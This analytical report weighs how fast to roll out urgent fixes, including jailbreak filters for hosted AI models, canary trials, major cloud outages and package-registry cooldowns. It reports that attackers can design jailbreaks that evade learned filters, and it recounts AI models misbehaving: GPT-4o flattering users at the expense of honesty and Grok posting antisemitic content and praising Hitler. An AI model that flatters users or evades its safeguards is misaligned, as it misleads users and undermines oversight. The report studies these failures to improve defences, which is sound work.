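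The results of Peng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their best filter let through sixteen times as many altered attacks as attacks of the kind it had seen. They tested only alterations they had chosen themselves, and they note that attackers who know how the defense learns may be able to design attacks that evade it.

A narrow fix mostly stops people who copy a known jailbreak, and does much less against a skilled team writing its own. If the jailbreak text is already circulating, many people will copy it, so a fix that blocks only that text is worth releasing within hours. If one researcher has reported it in confidence, the developer can spend a few days generating variants so that the fix also blocks more related jailbreaks.

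OpenAI also tests Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Software engineers call this regression testing. It checks whether a later fix has made an old jailbreak work again, but it can't find jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

### Effects on unrelated behavior

Fine-tuning a model to refuse one thing can also change how it does something else. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was not a safety fix, but it showed how far new training can shift a model's general manner.

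Little public evidence isolates the effects of safety fixes. On OpenAI's challenging test conversations, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 for avoiding forbidden gore, down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5, while its scores in most other categories stayed close or improved. The two models differ in many ways, so nobody can tell from these scores which change was responsible. A developer could isolate the effect of a fix by fine-tuning a copy of the current model on that fix alone, then testing both versions on unrelated skills. Publishing the results would give other developers a first estimate of q for this type of fix.

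Until they have one, the classifier is usually the safer choice in an emergency. A bad classifier blocks things it shouldn't, which is annoying but limited, whereas a model with bad weights can give wrong answers that look right.

### How these repairs differ from software patches

| | Program on customers' machines | Hosted AI model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay once the fix is out | Often weeks, unless updates are automatic | None for users to add | Up to each user, and possibly endless |
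| What attackers learn from the fix | They can compare the old and new programs | They can see only what the service now refuses | They can study both versions |
| How a fault shows | Often as a crash | As needless refusals or worse answers | The same, often out of the developer's sight |
| Rollback | Works if the machine still starts | Works on every copy | The developer can't force it |

Attackers learn less from a fix to a hosted model than from a software patch. Brumley and colleagues could find a vulnerability by comparing two versions of a program, but outsiders can't download a hosted model's classifier. They can send requests and see which ones it blocks, which is slower and gives the developer a chance to notice. Once the fix has reached every copy, the old version is no longer there to attack. This weakens the "armed with an exploit" argument against staging. The stronger argument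 is that people who already have the jailbreak can still use it on copies that don't have the fix yet.

Faults in these fixes are harder to notice, because a classifier that wrongly refuses nurses and students looks to the developer much like one that is working correctly. The developer can count the refusals, but someone has to read a sample to estimate how many were mistakes.

User complaints help only if users know what happened. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on help with developing advanced language models. After AI researchers criticised this, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company also warned that false positives might rise as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

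A faulty classifier is easier to roll back than the CrowdStrike update that crashed computers, because the classifier doesn't stop the developer from replacing it. Rolling it back does reopen the jailbreak, just as removing a software patch reopens a security hole. OpenAI has to train some of its newer classifiers separately for each model because they use patterns in the model's internal activity, so returning to old weights may also mean returning to the matching classifier.

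In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often add a check that permanently blocks a particular bad input. A model or classifier learns from examples to separate allowed content from forbidden content, and CNAS points out that no amount of data makes that separation perfect. For the same effort, an AI developer is likely to get a less complete fix with less clear side effects.

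### Models that no one can recall

None of the developer's advantages apply to an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers. It can also publish a better filter, like the one Peng and colleagues placed in front of two such models. A company running a chatbot for its customers may well install the filter, but someone who wants the model for an attack will leave it out.

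For open-weight models, releasing a fix a few hours sooner or later makes little difference to misuse, and nearly all the useful testing has to happen before the model's first release. Open-weight models also affect how urgently a hosted model needs fixing. One of the models that could write the same exploit code as Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series that includes open-weight models. When attackers can get the same help from a model they have already downloaded, they gain very little if a developer spends another day testing a fix for a hosted model.

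## What a trial stage catches and what it misses

Testing a fix for another day is worth the delay only if it is likely to reveal faults that the first hour did not. Some faults crash a machine in the first minute, so a longer trial isn't needed to catch them. Others depend on data that hasn't arrived yet, or change an AI model's answers in ways that nobody is measuring, and a longer trial can miss those too.

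### The chance of seeing a fault at least once

Suppose a fault strikes each use of a program with probability p, independently of every other use. All n uses go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the fault appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fix might crash one machine in a thousand when it loads, because it clashes with an uncommon piece of hardware. If 10,000 canary machines each load it once, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. With 3,000 machines, the chance is still 95%. The supplier learns of any crashes as soon as the machines have loaded the fix. Waiting until the next day adds little, because a machine without that hardware will load the fix safely every time.

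A fault in one of every 100,000 conversations with an AI model takes much longer to appear. After 100,000 conversations, the chance that it has appeared at least once is only 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000. The time this takes depends on traffic. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had just one conversation a week and OpenAI released a change to 1% of them, the trial would cover about 30,000 conversations an hour.

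| Length of trial | Conversations | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 5% |
| 1 hour | 30,000 | 26% |
| 10 hours | 300,000 | 95% |
| 24 hours | 710,000 | 99.9% |

Real users have more conversations than that, so a large developer could probably finish sooner. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would need more than a year to reach 95%, but it would also have far fewer users to harm. At ChatGPT's size, this fault would spoil 5,000 conversations a week.

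### Recognizing the fault

In the table, a fault counts as found when it first occurs, but someone also has to recognize it. A bad answer doesn't trigger an alert the way a crash does, and many users who receive a bad answer will never report it.

If r is the chance that someone recognizes a faulty answer and tells the developer, p in the formula becomes p × r. When r is one in a hundred, the developer needs 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of hearing about the fault. Reaching that number takes six weeks with the 1% trial and about ten hours with the whole fleet.

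Engineers therefore find this fault much sooner with a full release, but with either method it has affected about 300 conversations by the time they find it. The canary reduces the harm after detection. If engineers need two more days to confirm and remove the fault, it affects about 1,400 more conversations in a full release and about 14 more in the canary.

An urgent fix can't wait six weeks. But if an automatic check recognized every faulty answer, r would rise to one and the 1% trial would need only ten hours. Improving the check saves more time here than enlarging the canary group by any plausible amount.

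The formula also assumes that the canary group uses the program the same way everyone else does. If the input that triggers a fault never occurs in that group, p is zero there, and no number of uses will reveal the fault.

### Crashes within minutes

CrowdStrike's July 2024 file crashed almost every machine that received it while running the vulnerable version of the sensor, so a canary group would have started to crash within minutes. Waiting half an hour would have been enough to catch the fault in this routine release.

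Even with a canary stage, CrowdStrike would have had to count the canary machines separately from the rest of the fleet. A machine stuck in a restart loop may never send a crash report, so the clearest sign of trouble is that it stops sending data. If every machine in a 1% canary group had stopped, the drop could have passed for the usual weekly variation in the fleet-wide total, but a separate count would have fallen to zero.

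CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and releases to successively wider groups, with more bake time after each. It checks for crashes, slower machines and surges in false detections, where the sensor flags harmless activity as an attack. A false detection takes longer to confirm than a crash because someone has to decide whether the activity was harmless.

A safety filter for AI models can fail as suddenly as a security program. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the filtering service behind all Gemini models caused the service to mishandle certain requests and reduced its capacity. Customers got overload errors for almost two hours. An automatic alarm went off after 17 minutes, and engineers restored the old configuration.

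A canary server with ordinary traffic would probably have received the troublesome requests about as often as any other server, so a half-hour trial might have been enough there too. Google didn't explain what the change was for, so it's unclear whether it was urgent. It promised mandatory checks during future rollouts.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

Google had already staged the rollout of the code that failed in its much larger outage of 12 June 2025. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's quota. On 29 May, engineers began releasing code for extra quota checks, one region at a time. The faulty part "was never exercised during this rollout" because it ran only after a certain kind of policy change, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025).

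That change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and it contained blank fields. Google's system copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control then ran the new code everywhere, failed on the blank fields and crashed each time it restarted. The outage lasted about three hours and affected dozens of products, including Gmail and the Gemini service, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a log of Google's status messages.

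More bake time for the code would not have helped, because its p was zero until the policy change arrived. CrowdStrike's mismatched template had been dormant in the same way. As far as Google's account shows, neither the quota feature nor the policy change was an urgent fix.

A *feature flag* lets engineers install new code everywhere but turn it on for a few projects at a time, starting with their own. Google says one would have exposed the fault during testing. That would have worked if the blank fields had arrived while only Google's own projects were using the new checks. But if every earlier policy had been complete, engineers might have turned the checks on everywhere before the first blank field arrived.

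Staging data as well as code offers better protection. Google has promised to stage even data that the business wants everywhere at once, according to its report in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an outage page from an affected customer. A blank field would then crash one region before it reached the others.

Engineers can also look for dormant faults without waiting. CrowdStrike now tests every field of a template with a specific value instead of a wildcard. It has also used *fuzz testing*, which feeds a program many unusual or malformed inputs to see whether any make it fail. In the laboratory, either method can run unused code that a canary group might not reach for months.

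Small trials can also miss problems that appear only at large scale, such as one that slowed Google's recovery from its outage. Engineers used an emergency switch built into the new code to turn off the faulty checks in every region within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and recovery in one central US region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

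The smaller regions recovered first, so a trial of the switch in one of them would probably have gone well. Some faults appear only when a large part of a fleet does the same thing at once, and a canary group is too small to cause them.

### Faults in an AI model's behavior

Developers' accounts and press reports give approximate times for eight changes that made a model's answers worse:

| Change | Time before the first repair or withdrawal |
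|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours |
| Grok's code, July 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days |
| Claude Code's wordiness instruction, April 2026 | 4 days |
| Claude's corrupted output, August 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | 34 days |

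Developers dealt with the most blatant faults soonest. One post praising Hitler is enough to show that something is wrong, but a model that is working properly could still produce a single piece of poor code. None of the eight changes was an urgent fix, so they are better evidence about how developers detect faults than about whether haste causes them.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported flattery, and several of the expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release tests did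 not include an evaluation for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was especially weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a new training signal for this update. Users who enjoy flattery will press thumbs-up in both cases, and OpenAI believes the ratings helped push the model toward agreeing with people.

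More users or more days would therefore have made OpenAI surer of a misleading result. The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs, and the flattery was probably common enough to occur many times in even a small test. The test included no way to recognize it. A sycophancy evaluation, or a rule that testers' doubts could stop a release, would have been more useful than a longer wait.

A longer trial might have helped if OpenAI had measured effects that take time to appear. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A developer has to wait a month to find out whether people still value a model's advice after a month. That wait is reasonable for an update meant to change a model's personality, as this one was, but not for a fix that has to stop an attack.

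OpenAI repaired the fault in two steps. By Sunday, two days after the release, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. This gave them time for the rollback, which began on Monday and took a day because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The company then changed its release rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and their known weaknesses, which could raise r by telling users what to look for.

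### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that got past canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks. The longest-lasting one began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.

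A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one bad answer. About 30% of Claude Code users during the fault had at least one message misrouted. These errors weren't independent, because a user whose message went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users had problems for hours while others saw nothing unusual, which made the complaints look contradictory.

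Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation, perhaps because so few answers were misrouted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 4% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of answers are misrouted, the overall thumbs-down rate rises only from 2% to 2.016%. Anthropic would need about 12 million rated answers from the affected version, and as many from a healthy one, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 2.32%, and about 32,000 rated answers from each version would be enough.

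Ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find this fault in a canary group. Anthropic could have found it much faster by counting the short requests that reached the long-conversation servers. Waiting longer did not help by itself, since the fault ran at a low level for 24 days before the load change.

The company gives several other reasons for the slow detection. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. And the three faults overlapped, with different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

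The second fault was easier to recognize. From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions, or obvious errors to appear in code. A program can count stray characters in thousands of answers within seconds, so an automated check could have caught the fault during a short trial. Anthropic added such a check after withdrawing the setting on 2 September.

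The third came from a repair. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

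This is the closest of Anthropic's cases to a bad fix, but it wasn't urgent, because the workaround had already been in place for about eight months. Another week of the same tests might easily have missed the problem again. A more direct test would have compared the shortcut's choices with those of an exact calculation under many different loads. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

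It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. Continuous evaluation matters for the routing fault because the change that made the fault severe came more than three weeks after it began. A trial stage that had ended on 6 August would have given engineers no data about the load on 29 August.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic again had complaints about declining quality and again found three causes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that one was the system prompt instruction to write less. Even the longer wait, with weeks of internal testing, had not revealed the harm. Engineers found it only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A better measure would have prevented this failure.

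Another cause could not have appeared in a short trial. To save time and money, Anthropic changed Claude Code on 26 March to discard old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It should have done this once, but because of a programming error it kept discarding earlier reasoning at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

For the first hour after release, no new session could have triggered the fault, so a canary group with a 30-minute bake time would have shown no sign of it. A longer trial would have caught it only if people left their work and came back to it, and somebody connected the forgetfulness with the change. The error passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

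A long trial that included interrupted sessions and checked what Claude still remembered would probably have caught the error. Better code review might have caught it before any trial. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related code, it found the error, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The third cause was a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. In tests, the change made the program slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter. The tests seem to have been right about the direction of both effects, but Anthropic misjudged how users would weigh them, and it reversed the change after 34 days. Asking trial users which version they preferred might have settled this earlier.

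All three changes were meant to make a product faster or less wordy, so no attacker would have gained from a delay. Anthropic has since promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised *soak periods*, another name for bake time, and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence.

### Grok, May and July 2025

The Grok failures were much easier to see. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, called the change unauthorized in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Users noticed the behavior, and xAI fixed it after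 a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, as the company admitted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The same person could presumably have skipped a trial stage, so neither a longer wait nor a better measure would have prevented the failure. xAI needed a release system that technically refuses any change without a second person's approval. It had reason to build one already, since The Decoder describes a similar unauthorized change in February.

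xAI promised such checks, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and public copies of Grok's prompts. Within two months it had a worse failure. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it says, an update to other code accidentally brought old instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

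xAI first saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Its engineers then removed instructions and ran experiments to find which ones were responsible. As Willison (2025) quotes, the culprits included a line telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The second is dangerous on a public network, because a hateful post then invites a hateful reply.

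The company could have run those experiments before the release. It could also have tried the update on a small share of replies for an hour or two, with a classifier checking them for hate speech. The fault did not take days to develop, so a short trial would probably have caught it if a person or a program had been checking the answers.

This assumes that xAI identified the right change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points instead to an instruction xAI gave Grok in its public prompt over the 4 July weekend, not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. If that instruction was the main cause, the faulty version was live for several days and xAI had chosen the wording on purpose. In a later letter to lawmakers, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI called the update unintended and its head of legal affairs blamed "a bug, plain and simple".

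Test results from before the release could help settle the matter. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked xAI whether its evaluations had shown any sign of antisemitism before the May and July updates and, if so, why it had released them. If they had, it would mean that xAI ignored a good enough measure, as OpenAI did with its uneasy testers; otherwise, it would mean that xAI's tests didn't look for one of the best-known failures of chatbots.

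On either account, the July update was not an urgent fix. xAI's repairs to its Grok 4 model later that month were closer to one. When asked for its surname, the model had searched the web, found a viral joke and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt, published the new wording and promised to monitor the results and adjust further, according to Willison (2025). xAI did not say whether it had tried the change on a small group first.

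### How long to watch an urgent fix

These cases suggest that the chance of catching a bad fix, d in the supplier's model, rises quickly at the start of a trial and then levels off. Suppose that 60% of bad fixes crash or cause errors within ten minutes, while the other 40% are dormant or change behavior that nobody is measuring. Then d is 0.6 after ten minutes and still about 0.6 after ten hours. The extra hours give attackers more time but catch few, if any, more bad fixes.

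If engineers add a check that recognizes half of the remaining faults within those ten minutes, d rises to 0.8 with no extra exposure. They can often prepare the check before any emergency, because each type of fix has fairly predictable faults. A faulty program update will probably crash machines or slow them down, and a faulty jailbreak filter will most likely over-refuse.

Suppose a developer tries an urgent new filter on 30,000 conversations over an hour, and it blocks 60 that the old filter would have allowed. If 5% of such blocks are mistakes, someone who reads all 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Almost any filter makes some mistakes, so finding one isn't a reason to stop. But if half of the blocks are mistakes, the reader will usually find between 22 and 38 mistakes, far more than the three expected at 5%. The developer can decide within a couple of hours whether the fix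 is worth its side effects, though only for the kinds of requests that came in during that hour.

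## Who tests a fix if everyone waits

A trial can find problems only if someone runs the new version. A supplier with automatic updates can pick the first machines itself, but customers who choose when to update would mostly prefer someone else to go first. Beattie and colleagues, who suggested waiting 10 or 30 days to patch, said in a footnote that their advice would become "much less effective" if everyone followed it, but added that they didn't expect everyone to do so.

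Suppose a patch crashes one machine in a thousand, and a million machines need it. If 1% of the machines get it on the first day, about ten crash, and the other owners can learn from the crash reports. If everyone waits ten days, nobody discovers the problem during the wait, and about 1,000 machines crash when it ends. Attackers also have those ten days to exploit a million unpatched machines.

Beattie and colleagues were counting on organizations that patch immediately as a matter of policy, and wanted them to continue because their bug reports help everyone else. But Crispin Cowan, who co-wrote the paper, had written in 2001 that rushed patches sometimes break things, "teaching admins to let someone else go first".

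### The attack that a cooldown answers

The same problem came up again in 2025 and 2026, in a dispute among open-source programmers. Most programs include *packages*, code that other people have written and shared through public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A new version normally becomes available to everyone as soon as its maintainer uploads it. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can therefore publish a malicious version, and automatic update tools may pull it into other people's software within minutes.

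GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack of this kind from September 2025. The attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up his login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, the packages were downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded it. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

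A *cooldown* is a user's rule not to install a new release until it has been public for a set time. The programmer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, after looking at ten prominent attacks from the previous two years. In eight of them, someone stopped the attackers in less than a week, according to greg.heffner.live, so a seven-day wait would have kept the malicious version out. Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80% to 90% at no cost (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

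The sample of ten attacks is small and includes only those that somebody noticed. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents that found the same pattern, but those were "widely reported" cases too. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. An attacker who expects a three-day wait could write code that does nothing for the first four days.

### Whether scanners can replace early users

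Some of Woodruff's readers raised the problem from the 2002 footnote, asking whether attackers would have an extra week before anyone noticed if everyone waited a week. Woodruff replied in December 2025 that security vendors, maintainers and registry staff all have strong reasons to find malware before it reaches users. He also thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people will always want the newest version.

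Axios, another popular package, supports his first point. According to greg.heffner.live, a malicious version stayed available for about three hours, though the security company Socket flagged it about six minutes after publication. A scanner can examine a package without any customer installing it, so waiting can help even if every customer waits.

That answer works well for malware but poorly for honest mistakes. Scanners look for signs of malice, such as code that steals passwords. A well-meant change that crashes a program on one kind of hardware may show no such signs, and usually someone has to run it to find out. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) recommends waiting as protection against "compromised or broken" versions, but waiting gives little protection against broken ones if everyone does it.

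### Unpaid testers and upload queues

Cal Paterson objected to cooldowns on moral grounds in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026). He argued that they turn people who haven't set one up into "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", who get hacked so that others can be warned. He also thought cooldowns were easy to bypass by accident, since a programmer might set one for a project and then install a package by hand outside it. Anyone who did this with LiteLLM, a Python package that attackers had compromised, could have been hacked despite the cooldown.

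Paterson proposed an *upload queue*, in which the registry would hold every new release for a set time before anyone could install it normally. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, the public could see what had changed, and volunteers could try it. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, who might discover that someone had stolen their account. He pointed to Debian, a version of Linux that holds packages for two to ten days before moving them into its "testing" branch.

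Woodruff called this "directionally accurate" but said that people who wait rely on security companies, which profit from finding malware, not on other maintainers. He agreed that upload queues would be better, but thought instant publication would be hard to take away now that programmers expect it.

Paterson's moral charge is harder to defend. One reader of Brockmeier's article objected that it would also condemn anyone who stays on an older, stable version while others find the bugs in a new one. Another pointed out that an upload queue is a cooldown that the registry sets by default, with early users opting in. On that view, the two sides mostly disagree about the default. With optional cooldowns, many people go first because they never changed a setting, not because they chose to.

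A queue would also slow down people who build several packages that depend on one another. If a change has to pass through four packages in turn, and each spends three days in the queue, the last becomes available after twelve days. Another reader suggested letting anyone who explicitly asks for a new version install it immediately, which would solve this while still protecting people who update automatically.

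### The defaults of 2026

During 2026 several package tools made waiting the default, including pnpm and Yarn, which are alternatives to npm's own installer, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project.

| Tool | Date in 2026 | Default wait |
|---|---|---|
| npm's installer | February (option added) | None |
| pnpm 11 | 28 April | One day |
| Yarn 4.15 | 19 May | One day, for new projects |
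| Dependabot | 14 July | Three days, except for security updates |
| npm's registry | 28 July | Typically about five minutes, for a malware scan |

Some of these waits are weaker than they look. The one-day wait that Kochan announced in *pnpm 11.0* is not strict. According to pnpm's release notes, if pnpm selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. Yarn (2026) applied its default wait only to new projects. npm's installer still had no default wait when version 12 came out in July, according to blog.stephane-robert.info, so people who keep its default settings are still the first to install new releases.

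The registry's own wait is closest to Paterson's proposal, because it applies to every user. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that the scan can take 15 minutes or more at busy times, and that npm may then publish the release, block it or hold it for a person to review. Volunteers would need far longer than this automated scan takes to find an ordinary bug.

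A default wait can also delay a company's own fixes. In *ARTIFACTORY*, a support note for a product that companies use to store packages, Mansharof (2026) warns that the one-day defaults also apply to packages uploaded to the product. An engineer who fixes an internal package in the morning may be unable to install the fix until the next day without changing a setting.

### Security fixes that skip the wait

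Any cooldown is a problem for security fixes, because waiting leaves the vulnerability unpatched. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. pnpm has a command that checks a project for known vulnerabilities and exempts the fixed versions from the wait.

Exemptions give attackers a reason to disguise malware as a security fix. Whether the disguise works depends on who decides what counts as a security fix. On Debian, the person uploading a package marks how urgent it is, and one of Brockmeier's readers asked what would stop an attacker from doing the same. pnpm's rule is harder to abuse because it relies on a published security advisory and exempts only the lowest version that fixes the vulnerability. If that version is 2.4.1, an attacker who hijacks the package and publishes 2.4.2 as a "critical security fix" gets no exemption under this rule.

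An attacker could still try to get a false advisory published. One of Brockmeier's readers said that anyone can issue a CVE, but another replied that few attackers would want to draw that much attention to a malicious upload. The attention may come too late if tools act on an advisory within minutes, so someone should check each advisory before it triggers an exemption.

An attacker might instead help write a real fix and hide a second flaw in it. The advisory would be genuine, so only careful code review could catch the flaw. Users can usually override their own cooldowns, so an attacker might also persuade some of them to do so with a convincing message that an update can't wait.

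npm has several safeguards that don't depend on anyone labeling a release correctly:

- The malware scan covers all new releases, including security fixes, and usually costs only minutes.
- Maintainers can choose to hold each release until a person approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with automated publishing, so that an attacker who controls only the automated system can't release anything.
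- When someone changes the email address on a high-impact account or uses a recovery code, npm stops the account from publishing for 72 hours, as InfoQ (2026) reports.

The last safeguard could also delay a real fix. A maintainer who loses a phone and has to use a recovery code might be unable to publish an urgent fix for three days, unless another maintainer can publish it.

A rough calculation shows when the exemption is worth the risk. One of Brockmeier's readers imagined a hole that attackers think is worth probing for on only 1% of websites a day. The chance that they reach a given vulnerable site within three days is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If a malicious release does as much harm as a break-in and would always be exposed within three days, the exemption is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 3% of exempted releases are malicious. The true share is probably much lower. But if attackers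 reach only one site in 10,000 each day, the threshold falls to 0.03%, which makes waiting more attractive.

Upload queues also create a problem for security fixes. If the registry shows the changes publicly, as Paterson suggested, attackers can work backwards from the fix, as Brumley and colleagues did, before users can install it normally. A registry could avoid this by showing security fixes only to its own staff and trusted scanners. Paterson notes that Debian's security team speeds up urgent releases. He also proposed a paid review for commercial releases in general, which would shorten the wait without skipping the automated checks.

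### Choosing who goes first

A supplier that controls its own updates can fill the first group with volunteers, its own machines or customers it picks without asking.

Volunteers have agreed to take the risk, and may watch for problems more carefully than other users. But their machines often differ from the rest of the fleet. For example, a hospital is unlikely to volunteer the computers on its wards. If a fix crashes machines with hardware that one in 1,000 has, testing it on 10,000 machines chosen at random is almost certain to reveal the crash. If only one in 10,000 of the volunteers' machines has that hardware, testing the fix on 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of revealing it.

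Many suppliers install a fix on their own machines first, which keeps it from outside attackers for a while and lets staff report problems directly. But a software company's laptops have little in common with the computers at an airline's check-in desks. Staff may also use a product differently from customers, and Anthropic's own use of Claude Code did not reveal the fault that made it lose its earlier reasoning.

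Customers picked at random resemble the fleet best. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes random selection for open-source packages. quad's *A spike for phased updates from npm* includes test code that decides when each user can have a release, based on the user's identifier and the package's name, version and publication time. If a registry drew a new 1% of users at random for each release, a typical user would go first about once in every hundred releases, and nobody would have to test every release.

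The drawback is that these customers haven't agreed to go first. Still, they are no worse off than if the supplier had sent the fix to everyone at once, since they would have received it at the same time. If the fix is urgent, they are also protected sooner than the customers who wait. With the figures used earlier in the supplier's model, a one-hour trial puts both groups at equal risk when attackers breach 0.02% of unpatched machines an hour. If attackers are faster than that, the customers who wait bear the greater risk, and they haven't agreed to it either.

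These averages don't show how much the harm varies between customers. A crash that might delay an office worker by half an hour could lead to a death in an emergency call center. A supplier should therefore tell customers in advance that it may choose them for a trial, and let those running critical systems opt out. Users of a hosted AI model have less control, because the developer decides which version they get and they may not know that a trial is under way.

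If every hospital opts out, a fault that affects only hospital software will first appear when the fix reaches all of them. Suppliers could reduce this problem by paying hospitals to run new fixes on a few spare machines set up like the ones on their wards. The payments could be small. If a crash on a spare machine costs $500 and one fix in a thousand causes one, going first costs the hospital an average of 50 cents per machine per fix.

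## Whether launch pressure counts as urgency

The main reason so far for cutting a trial short has been that users stay exposed to harm while a fix waits. AI developers often also have reason to hurry because a rival may launch first. Both situations can feel like emergencies inside a company, but they affect whether a trial is worth running in different ways.

In the supplier's model, a trial is worthwhile if q × d > h × T × C, meaning that it is likely to prevent more harm than attackers do during the wait. A jailbreak in active use raises h, but a rival's launch date doesn't. If an update closes no security hole and stops no harmful behavior, h is zero, so the right side is zero however long the trial lasts. Users then gain from any trial that might catch a fault.

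The developer may still lose money by waiting. Suppose 100 million people use its model, and an update has a 1% chance of a fault that would cost each of them $10 in wasted work. A three-day trial would catch half of such faults, so it saves users an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 × 100 million, or $5 million. The delay costs the developer $3 million in subscriptions that go to a rival. If the developer bears only a tenth of its users' losses, through refunds and cancellations, the trial saves it $0.5 million and costs it $3 million, so it skips the trial. The trial is still worthwhile overall, especially since the rival gains most of what the developer loses.

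### What users lose while a better model waits

Developers can fairly reply that this leaves out the benefit of the update. In the example, the trial saves each user an average of five cents. If the new version is worth more than that to each user over those three days, they would be better off getting it at once. Someone who pays $20 a month and finds the new version 10% more useful loses about 20 cents by waiting.

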